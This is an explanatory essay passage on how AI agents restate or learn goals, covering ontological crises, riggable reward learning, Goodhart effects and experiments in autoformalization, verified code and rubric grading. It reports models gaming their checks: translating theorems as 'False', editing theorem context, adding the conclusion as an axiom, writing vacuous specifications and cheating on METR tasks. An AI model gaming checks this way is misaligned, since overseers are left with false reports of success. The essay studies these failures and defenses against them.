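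A realistic agent may also refuse to learn. The LessWrong page *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. If its present utility function gives half a point for a sandwich at either address, and finding out where the customer is takes away 0.01, then looking first yields 0.49 and delivering blind yields 0.50, so the drone does not look. In 2011, the philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that judges each possible future by the utility functions that its evidence would support in that future. That agent expects 0.99 from looking first, so it looks. But it also judges by a utility function it does not have yet, much as the hedonistic agent does.

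### When the old goal has no value to give

The realistic agent behaves well only if its old goal can still rank the options. Everitt and colleagues guarantee this by defining a utility function that gives a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. No change of world model can make such a function undefined, so their theorem does not address ontological crises. It covers the percept-based kind of goal that de Blanc rejected. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, just as the controller might heat the sensor.

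If an agent's goal refers to things in the world that its new model does not contain, it can no longer make the comparison that kept it from choosing an easier goal. De Blanc's temperature agent would need to use its old goal to compare the outcomes of adopting a faithful translation and an easy one. But the old goal assigns no values to states of the new model, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either translation. The choice then depends on the procedure its designers gave it for restating goals. If that procedure gives any weight to expected success, an agent that was realistic before the crisis will choose as a hedonistic one would.

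The controller's old goal lacks a value only for the six mixed states, in which the reading, the air and the occupants disagree. Heating the air at the sensor usually produces a mixed state. To judge that action, the controller needs a convention for outcomes without a value, and the old goal does not supply one. Counting such outcomes as 0 would make the controller cautious, and ignoring them could make it reckless.

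A designer might instead keep the old model only to judge outcomes and let the controller use the new one for predictions. The controller would then classify each state of the new model as "warm" or "cold" the way the old model did, by the sensor reading. So it would heat the sensor, and this would fully satisfy the old goal, which never distinguished a high reading from a warm room.

It also doesn't help to let the agent choose its procedure for restating goals in advance, while its old goal still works. In the old model, the reading always rises together with the temperature of the air and the occupants. Every way of restating "warm" therefore has the same expected result, and the controller is as indifferent between them as the ignorant agent was about modifying itself. It would have no reason to reject the procedure that leads to the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

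The reply to the fear of cheating holds where the old concept survives the change of model. If temperature is a natural latent and the agent has found its counterpart in the new physics, the agent can apply its old goal to the new states and recognize how bad an easy substitute is. This protection is weakest where the goal splinters and the agent has several versions to choose from.

### Learning the goal from evidence the agent can influence

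If the old goal does not determine which version is right, the agent will have to learn this, for instance by asking. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to pursue while they are already pursuing it. A reward function is a rule that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. A learning process assigns each candidate reward function a probability of being the right one, given a complete history.

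In their running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If it must accept the answer of whichever parent it asks, it will ask its mother, and so in effect choose its own goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with, and riggable otherwise. Rigging can make an agent waste effort on an action that scores worse under every candidate goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking its mother, whichever career is right. It would then score higher in either career by asking its father. It still asks its mother, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points that way and only 1 point if it asks its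 father.

The controller could do the same when choosing whether to ask the owners' building manager, who thinks of heating in terms of sensor readings, or the occupants, who think of their own comfort. Suppose the manager's answer would give it the sensor version, which scores 0.99, and the occupants' answer would give it the comfort version, which scores 0.70. It would ask the manager even if doing so lowered its score by 0.10.

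A riggable agent may also avoid asking a question. The researchers trained simple learning agents on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and the parents to the west and east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had not asked a parent treated the two careers as equally likely. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the trained agent went for the money without asking. By its own estimate, its reward was half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function it received −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have given it 0.9. The agent already knew what the answer would be, but the learning process counted only answers the agent had received.

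An unriggable process is fair on average, but an agent can still manipulate it. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

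The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent can discover these facts but not change them. If μ stands for a possible environment and R for a reward function, the process must satisfy

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The sandwich drone would meet this condition if its goal were to bring the sandwich to wherever the customer is. The customer's location is a fact, so even a drone that judged by its present goal would pay 0.01 to find it out.

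A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to follow the instructions that someone would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on. The controller's goal could likewise be whichever version of "warm" the occupants would have chosen if the controller had never run.

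De Blanc's proposal is uninfluenceable in this sense if programmers follow his suggestion and translate the utility function into every candidate ontology before they turn the agent on. Each ontology then has a fixed goal, and the agent only has to find out which ontology is accurate. His formula compares predictions and contains no term for success, so an easy goal has no advantage. But programmers can do this only for ontologies they can list in advance.

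The counterfactual has a similar gap because its terms also need definitions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the learning process consists of asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent". For an agent in an ontological crisis, "the occupants" and "would have chosen" may be just as uncertain as "warm". They also expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal before it runs.

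### What happens to the features that a goal omits

Even if the agent cannot influence which version of its goal is chosen, that version may still be incomplete. Comfort might require warm air, warm walls and no draughts. A version that drops the draught condition is at least as easy to satisfy, whatever the controller does, because every outcome that meets all three conditions also meets the first two. Choosing the version that is easiest to satisfy therefore favours omissions, although people can also leave out conditions when they are not choosing this way.

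Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions are costly. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features that people value, such as the four they use for a system that recommends content: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The agent's goal mentions only some of them. The main theorem uses these conditions:

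- People's utility rises with every feature, but every feature also uses up a limited resource, so the agent can always get more of one by giving up some of another.
- The agent's goal rises with each feature it mentions and ignores at least one, and the agent pursues it all the way to the best value it can have.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if one goes far enough in any direction, the world becomes either impossible or undesirable.
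- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes people's utility down to any level, however low, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition about bounded sets is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete goal that an agent could pursue without limit while people's utility kept returning above a fixed level. The condition holds, for example, if total resource use and total utility are each sums over the features, increasing a feature always takes at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resource spent on a feature falls toward zero as the feature grows.

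In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, people's utility is the sum of the four features, and the sum of the features' squares cannot exceed 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0, and take invented starting values of 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, which give a utility of 18. If the system raises the first two features equally and lowers the other two equally, utility first climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues because its goal is still rising, and it stops when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1.

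The example shows why the last condition matters. The omitted features have fallen to their minimum, as they must whenever the process settles, but because that minimum is 0, the result is only disappointing. If diversity and well-being could keep falling below 0, and lowering them always released more resources, the loss would have no limit.

The controller may not meet the first condition, since warm air also warms the walls. When an omitted feature depends on one that the goal mentions, the controller will almost inevitably improve both. A draught is different, because the controller might leave a leaking window alone to save energy for heating. So which features compete for the same resources matters as much as how many the goal omits.

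Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss disappears if the agent holds the omitted features constant, because any progress toward its goal is then a real gain. People can also keep replacing the goal as the world changes, provided the agent wastes no resources and does not move faster than they can react.

Work on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests that optimizing a proxy does not inevitably harm the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and represents stronger optimization by raising the threshold that the proxy must exceed. In some cases the proxy stays informative and the true goal rises to its maximum, while in the strong version of the law the true goal falls to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends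 on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how probable very large discrepancies are. As this tail grows heavier relative to that of the true goal, optimizing the proxy becomes first useless and then harmful.

If the controller's sensor is off by at most half a degree, a reading of 30 degrees is good evidence of a hot room. If someone can put a heater beside the sensor, it can read 20 degrees too high, and the most probable cause of a very high reading is the heater. The sensor is a good guide on ordinary days but fails at the high readings that an optimizer tries to reach.

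A more pessimistic theorem concerns how much a designer would have to convey to make a goal safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment well and optimizes a fixed goal defined over outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, which is no higher than what people could expect from an agent that acted without any information. For performance to stay at or above V, they prove, the agent's goal must contain at least

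(1/p) · D(V‖q)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here q is slightly more than the expected performance of an agent that optimizes an arbitrary goal, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The remaining term, p, is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a well-informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Marklund and colleagues call this chance attainability too, but they apply it to single outcomes and not to versions of a goal.

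With invented values of 0.5 for V, 0.01 for q and one in a million for p, D is about 2.3 bits and the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that for an agent that maintains software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

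The theorem depends on the severe assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Concepts exist largely to let us infer one from another. A controller told that people like a room at 21 degrees does not need a separate instruction for 21.1. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value and argue that grouping does not help if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But p is then the attainability of the most attainable group. If a broad group such as "the occupants are comfortable" is attainable with probability 0.70 in a typical building, 1/p is at most about 1.4 and the bound requires very little. The theorem is alarming for goals that must distinguish among enormous numbers of detailed, improbable futures, but much less so for goals built from a few broad, reachable concepts.

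They also prove that limiting the agent can help. Under mild conditions, however little information a goal is allowed to contain, there is some goal with that much information that produces better results than acting without information, provided the agent is constrained to the right degree. The constraint keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of an uninformed agent. The theorem does not specify how tight the constraint should be.

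In the building example, the occupants' comfort depends on what the controller is able to do. Suppose its goal is the sensor reading and it cannot heat the air at the sensor separately. Its best action is to heat the room, which satisfies the goal with probability 0.95 and makes the occupants comfortable with probability 0.60. If an engineer then installs a small heater beside the sensor, the controller will use it to pursue the same goal, and the probability of comfort falls to 0.05. A controller whose goal was comfort would leave the new heater off.

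## Experiments on AI systems that restate a task and are then scored on it

In theory, an agent will drift toward easy versions of its goal if its chances of success have any influence on how it restates the goal. In the closest experimental tests, language models translate a task from ordinary language into a formal one and are then scored on the result. These experiments show how a system chooses among several readings of a task when some are easier to score well on. They can't show what happens when an old concept loses its meaning, because the models' picture of the world stays the same.

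### Two checks on a translation into Lean

In autoformalization, a machine translates a theorem from ordinary mathematical prose into a programming language like Lean, in which a computer can check definitions, theorems and proofs. This resembles explication because it replaces an inexact statement with one that has explicit rules.

A translation has to compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, and it has to mean the same as the original. The first check is automatic and reliable, and it roughly corresponds to Carnap's exactness. The second corresponds to similarity. Lean cannot check this because it processes only the translation, so a person or another language model has to compare the two.

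*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example of how subtle the second check can be. A textbook theorem states that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model translated this into Lean almost word for word, and the result compiled. But Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when no ordinary inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the translated theorem is false. One of three human reviewers and one of two language models that graded the translation gave it full marks.

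This error is the closest thing in these experiments to a change of ontology, because "inverse" means something slightly different in the new vocabulary. However, the reviewers could still compare the textbook's concept with Mathlib's, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis has given up the model in which its old concept was defined.

### How far compiling overstates fidelity

In 2025, formal statements often compiled but had the wrong meaning. In *IndiMathBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4 wrote Lean that compiled for 77.9% of the problems but had the right meaning for only 21.5%. According to *Lean-GAP* (2026), the FormalMATH team, which built another collection, rejected 60.7% of the well-formed statements when it checked their meaning.

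Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for fidelity. To test this rule, three people scored 59 translations without knowing the verdicts. The rule matched the majority's judgment on 54. Of the other five, it accepted two that the majority thought were wrong and rejected three they thought were right.

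| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools, including feedback from Lean | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For GPT-5.2 with tools, most of the gap comes from real errors. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the rule and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

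For the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge, and it rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections using Lean and found a translation error in only four. They attributed most of the others to the judge marking down unusual but equivalent ways of writing a statement. In nine cases, Lean proved that two translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

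This evidence is limited because Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and the same review missed about one error in six in a test on translations that people had already judged. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the best models now make far fewer mistakes on this kind of material. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used a different test, which relies on each problem having only one right answer. It flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and 5.4% of the statements from three weaker open models. The test detects only some kinds of error, so the true error rates are probably higher.

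A judge also becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% are. People relying on the judge might reasonably start to ignore it, and would then miss the rare real error.

### Pressure from the compiler

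Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 with each combination of three tools. With no tools, 54 of its 227 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. When it could submit drafts to Lean, read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback greatly increased the number accepted, but the number that compiled with the wrong meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. The accepted share of compiled translations fell from 83% to 63%.

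Any change that removes a compiler error counts as progress, even one that drops a condition of the theorem. In one translation, a condition about every loop in a region became a condition that never used the loop, so it always held. With feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations when the model took one or two steps, but only 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Some of this drop must come from harder theorems needing more steps, so it does not prove that the extra attempts made the translations worse.

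When the model could also look up Mathlib's definitions, the figure fell from 76 to 57. That makes sense if the model made some of the errors because it didn't know what the new vocabulary meant.

### Rewarding only one of the checks

In reinforcement learning, unlike in these GPT-5.2 runs, a program learns from its score, because training makes rewarded answers more likely. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *FormaRL* to train a small language model to translate mathematics. The small model received a reward of 1 if its translation compiled and a larger model judged that the meaning matched, and 0 otherwise. On a set of undergraduate problems, the share of translations that passed both checks rose from about 4% to 26%.

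Huang and colleagues then removed each check in turn. Without the check on meaning, the model learned to write a plausible name for the theorem and give "False" as the whole statement. All its translations compiled, but none had the right meaning. Without the compiler, it learned to copy sentences from the original problem into its answer. The judge rated 74.66% of these answers consistent with the problem, but only 0.27% compiled.

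Restating a task as "False" was easy under this reward, which required the statement to compile but did not require a proof. Nobody can prove "False", so if the reward had been for proofs, the model would have done better with something trivially true. The easiest version of a goal therefore depends on exactly what earns the score.

Even with both checks in place, a translator can get a wrong translation past the judge by trying often enough. One judge that Huang and colleagues tested, a small Qwen model, rejected 79.68% of deliberately wrong translations of the undergraduate problems. If a translator submits eight wrong versions and the judge's verdicts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7968⁸, or about 84%. An agent that generated many restatements of its goal and kept one that passed would have the same advantage over its checker.

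The researchers found no sign that their model had learned to fool the judge. Of the trained model's translations that compiled, people accepted 38.8% and the judge accepted 50.4%. For another translator without this training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, so the training had not widened the gap. But the model was small and trained on only 859 problems, and a stronger one might find more weaknesses in the judge.

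### When an extra check helps

One might respond by adding more judges. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, worked out how much good an imperfect check can do in a system that revises a translation until it passes. Let *w* be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong translation that has passed every check, and *c* the share for which it returns a right one. Now add another check. Of the translations the system would have returned, it wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right ones and misses a share *m* of the wrong ones. If the system produces the same sequence of drafts as before, the new value of *w* lies between

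*m* · *w* and *w* + *c* · *f*.

With invented values of 0.20 for *w*, 0.60 for *c*, 0.25 for *m* and 0.10 for *f*, this gives a range from 0.05 to 0.26. The extra check might remove three quarters of the wrong results, but it might also add to them, because the system has to revise any right translation that the check rejects and may get the revision wrong.

The theorem assumes that the drafts do not depend on the checks. A model trained against a check starts to produce different drafts, including ones the check tends to miss, so the upper limit no longer holds.

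The order of priority among the checks also matters. Xu and colleagues' system kept every revision that brought the translation closer to passing the proof checker, including some that its own judges had flagged for changing the meaning. Carnap left open how to rank similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, and a designer who ranks exactness first can expect similar losses of meaning.

### Writing the statement and proving it

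A system has a stronger incentive to weaken a statement if it also has to prove it. *GAR* (2025) trained a theorem prover that could correct its own work, and normally penalized it for changing the theorem it was supposed to prove. Without the penalty, the prover began to simplify the theorems, and by the fourth step of training it had modified 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%.

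A simple check on the wording does not solve the problem. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of successful proofs rose sharply around step 80. The reward program checked that the proof was valid Lean and that the theorem's definition was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, which helps determine what the theorem means. The researchers wrote a program to inspect each proof's structure for such cheating and resumed training from step 80, after which the cheating largely disappeared.

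Models seem to behave better without a reward. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It first translated the premises into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove or disprove the conclusion. A model could cheat very easily by adding the conclusion to the axioms.

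The researchers found no systematic cheating when the models did the whole job in one pass. When the models could choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right, and they often reported that they could not decide. In another test, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, and the models usually admitted failure when that answer was wrong. A language model classified the 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs and judged that 95 of them came from faithful translations. In some of the runs with an assigned answer, the researchers also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. This seemed to raise the unfaithful share of the errors from 16.0% to 34.7%, but there were only 29 unfaithful cases in total.

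Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. The first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and the second had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 still added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs, and in over half of these it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It usually seems to have done this after an honest attempt had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed anything in the second stage, and its errors were in the first-stage translation.

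One problem shows the difference. A premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. No premise connected Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported that the answer was uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It noted in its written reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

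A program could detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful translation was consistent throughout, so this comparison could not reveal it, and the language model checking for unfaithful translations missed it too. Separating the writer from the prover therefore stops the prover from quietly changing the task, if the separation is enforced. It does not catch a bad translation, which has to be compared with the original wording.

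The provers in *GAR* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* cheated far more often than the models in this study. This may well be because training rewarded the provers for successful proofs, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing by admitting failure. But the studies used different models and problems, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Programs that meet their own specifications

A similar problem arises in software verification. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer writes a specification along with the code. Its most important part is the postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result whenever the program finishes. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input. If a model writes both, it can make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires very little.

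Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, faced this problem early. Their system used a language model to translate Dafny programs into Verus, and used the successful translations as examples for the next round. A trivial specification that slipped through could therefore have led to many more. They added three filters:

- A list of rules rejected programs that used known loopholes, such as an instruction to assume something false, from which anything follows.
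- A language model compared each translation with the original program and rejected it if the purpose or the method had changed.
- An "exploit model" looked for a trivial program that met the specification, such as one that always returned an empty list. If it found one, the system discarded the specification.

The exploit model is the most interesting of the three because it counts a specification's being easy to satisfy as evidence against it. It might have prevented the building controller's failure, since someone looking for an easy way to satisfy the sensor reading would quickly think of heating the sensor. It would also reject some good goals, because people sometimes want things that are easy to get.

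In its main test, *AlphaVerus* solved 33% of a standard set of programming problems. People had written the specifications for those problems, so the test does not measure how faithful the system's own specifications are.

Recent systems still need filters against trivial specifications. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true. Otherwise a trivial specification that verifies could earn more than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might learn to write trivial ones. Small models also write weak specifications when no training reward encourages them to. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B inserted checks into correct programs. On scales from 0 to 1, its checks scored 0.89 for being executable, 0.63 for holding when the program was correct, and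 0.26 for catching faulty versions of the program. A typical weak check required the length of a list to be at least zero.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description of what a program should do, together with code that might be wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was weak or that followed the code's mistake, so the faulty program passed verification. Better prompting did not entirely prevent this. Similarly, a controller might redefine "warm" as whatever temperature its heaters reach.

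In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified code. On 164 simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The 99.1% is therefore not a measure of correctness. The model was following the example in the prompt, which the researchers had copied from the earlier method and which also had no postcondition, so this was not cheating.

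Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a postcondition can pass it and still demand too little. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition refers to a definition, "MaxCorrect", that accepts any result that is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes. In two experiments with Rust, 11.48% and 14.82% of the programs that passed the check still failed tests that the system had not seen. Some of these failures may not be due to a bad specification.

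A better remedy is to run the postcondition on results that people know to be right and results they know to be wrong. A weak specification easily accepts the right results, but it also accepts wrong ones. Carnap's clear cases also include cases to which the old concept definitely did not apply, and these expose a definition that is too easy to satisfy. A similarity test for the controller would need to include many days on which the occupants were cold.

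### Rubrics and the models that satisfy them

Essays, advice and other open-ended answers have no verifier, so developers often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it, the reward is

R = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ,

where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *sₖ* is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Models increasingly write the rubrics as well, and some methods train the rubric writer together with the model that answers the questions.

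To test whether a rising score means better answers, *Rubric Dropout* uses two judges to grade each answer to questions held out of training. One is the model that assigns the training reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. The share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects directly measures how far the score has drifted from quality. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong. Because both judges use the same rubric, the comparison cannot detect anything important that it leaves out.

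*MetaRubric* (2026) tested the judges by deleting the part of an answer that met a criterion. The judges sometimes still awarded the point. Such an error can be enough to make training encourage an answer it should have discouraged. *MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training in response to these errors, in a way meant to preserve what the first version required. In that respect it resembles an agent that compares each restatement of its goal with the original.

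*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. It simulates a model that aims for undeserved high scores, then changes the rubric to catch the defects in that model's answers. The exploit model in *AlphaVerus* uses much the same idea.

There is less evidence about models that grade themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work suggesting that when a model grades itself against a rubric, its gains may not carry over to a stronger evaluator.

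### The same model under two readings of success

The research organization METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

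Both estimates use the same tasks and the same attempts by the model. They differ by a factor of more than 20 because one counts a task as complete when the scoring program reports success, and the other when the model does what the task's author wanted. Unlike the Lean translators, GPT-5.6 Sol did not write a new version of its task, so this is not an example of explication. But the gap suggests how much a capable system can gain from the easier reading of a task when nobody has ruled it out.

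## Extrapolating a goal cautiously when its meaning splits

An agent whose goal has several readings can keep every reading that fits what it knows and look for actions that do well on all of them. Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and others have developed this idea under the name concept extrapolation, which Franklin and colleagues define as extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

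The definition covers both very easy and very hard cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong places them on a continuum. It runs from whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour to extreme changes of ontology, where he says it is really not clear what to do. The experiments with this method are much closer to the easy end.

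In this method, a program finds several versions of the goal that all fit the past data, then looks for situations where they diverge. In those situations, it either acts on what the versions have in common or asks a person which one is right.

### Classifiers that learn to disagree

The first step is difficult because ordinary training produces only one version, usually a simple one. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands on snow and every fox on grass, a program may learn only to tell white from green. Training several programs separately does not help much, because each tends to learn the same simple rule.

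*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) deals with this by training classifiers to differ from each other. In its running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds both fit them perfectly. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the new situation, including some of a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

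The classifiers are separate "heads" on one neural network. They share the part that processes the image, but each gives its own answer. Training minimizes the sum

Σ error(i) + λ₁ · Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ · Σ imbalance(i),

where error(i) is how badly head *i* does on the labelled photographs, and I(i, j) is the mutual information between heads *i* and *j* on the unlabelled ones, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term penalizes a head that gives nearly every new photograph the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

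Suppose the new photographs show the four combinations of animal and background equally often. If both heads classify by the animal, each answer determines the other and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the second head always contradicts the first, which is useful because the two heads still rely on the same feature. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, the mutual information is 0, so training favours this pair.

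In the second stage, the program finds the new photographs on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head with the most correct answers. In the example, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird had water behind it and every labelled landbird had land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a program handled worst. The head their method selected scored 82.4%, compared with 36.0% when they trained two networks separately and selected between them in the same way. With four labels from the new situation, their method beat two others that used 128. On a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 55.0%, while a rival method tuned with extra labels scored 81.1%.

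The method depends heavily on the unlabelled examples. If the building controller's new data included no sunny days, a head that went by the sensor and a head that went by the air would give the same answers, and the training would separate the heads along some other difference that might not matter. The number of heads also limits how many solutions the set can cover. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which proposed a similar method at about the same time, explains that the set should be as spread out as possible because nobody knows in advance which classifier is right, and a set that covers the possible solutions is more likely to include one close to it.

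### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first used it to show that a trained agent can remain skilful in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a "spurious ratio", the share of cases in which a wrong rule agrees with the right one. The ratio for "go right" and "reach the coin" was 1 in these levels, so no amount of training on them could distinguish the two goals.

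In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem with concept extrapolation. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Because an agent that keeps moving right will often run into the coin by accident, they also tested a baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

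Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE. After ordinary training, it explored 50 of the new levels without reward and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent then maximized the average of the two hypotheses. For a second version, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the right hypothesis, which supplied a single bit of information. This version then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

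| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent was barely better than the baseline, and in some levels it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. The prudent agent's results show that keeping both hypotheses can help even without asking anyone which is right. But the two goals hardly conflict in this game, since the character can fetch the coin and then go right. Averaging the goals would be a worse compromise if getting the coin ended any chance of reaching the wall.

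The experiment is weak evidence for the general method. ACE was proprietary, so other researchers cannot check how it found the two hypotheses or whether it would find the right ones elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on only one game, where the two candidate goals were obvious. They also did not report how often an agent would get the coin if it received the true reward on the new levels, so it is unclear how often the agent missed the coin in the remaining 28% of levels because of a wrong goal rather than poor play.

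### Removing the ambiguity during training

Designers who know which two things they have confounded may not need to extrapolate. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with more varied training levels. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

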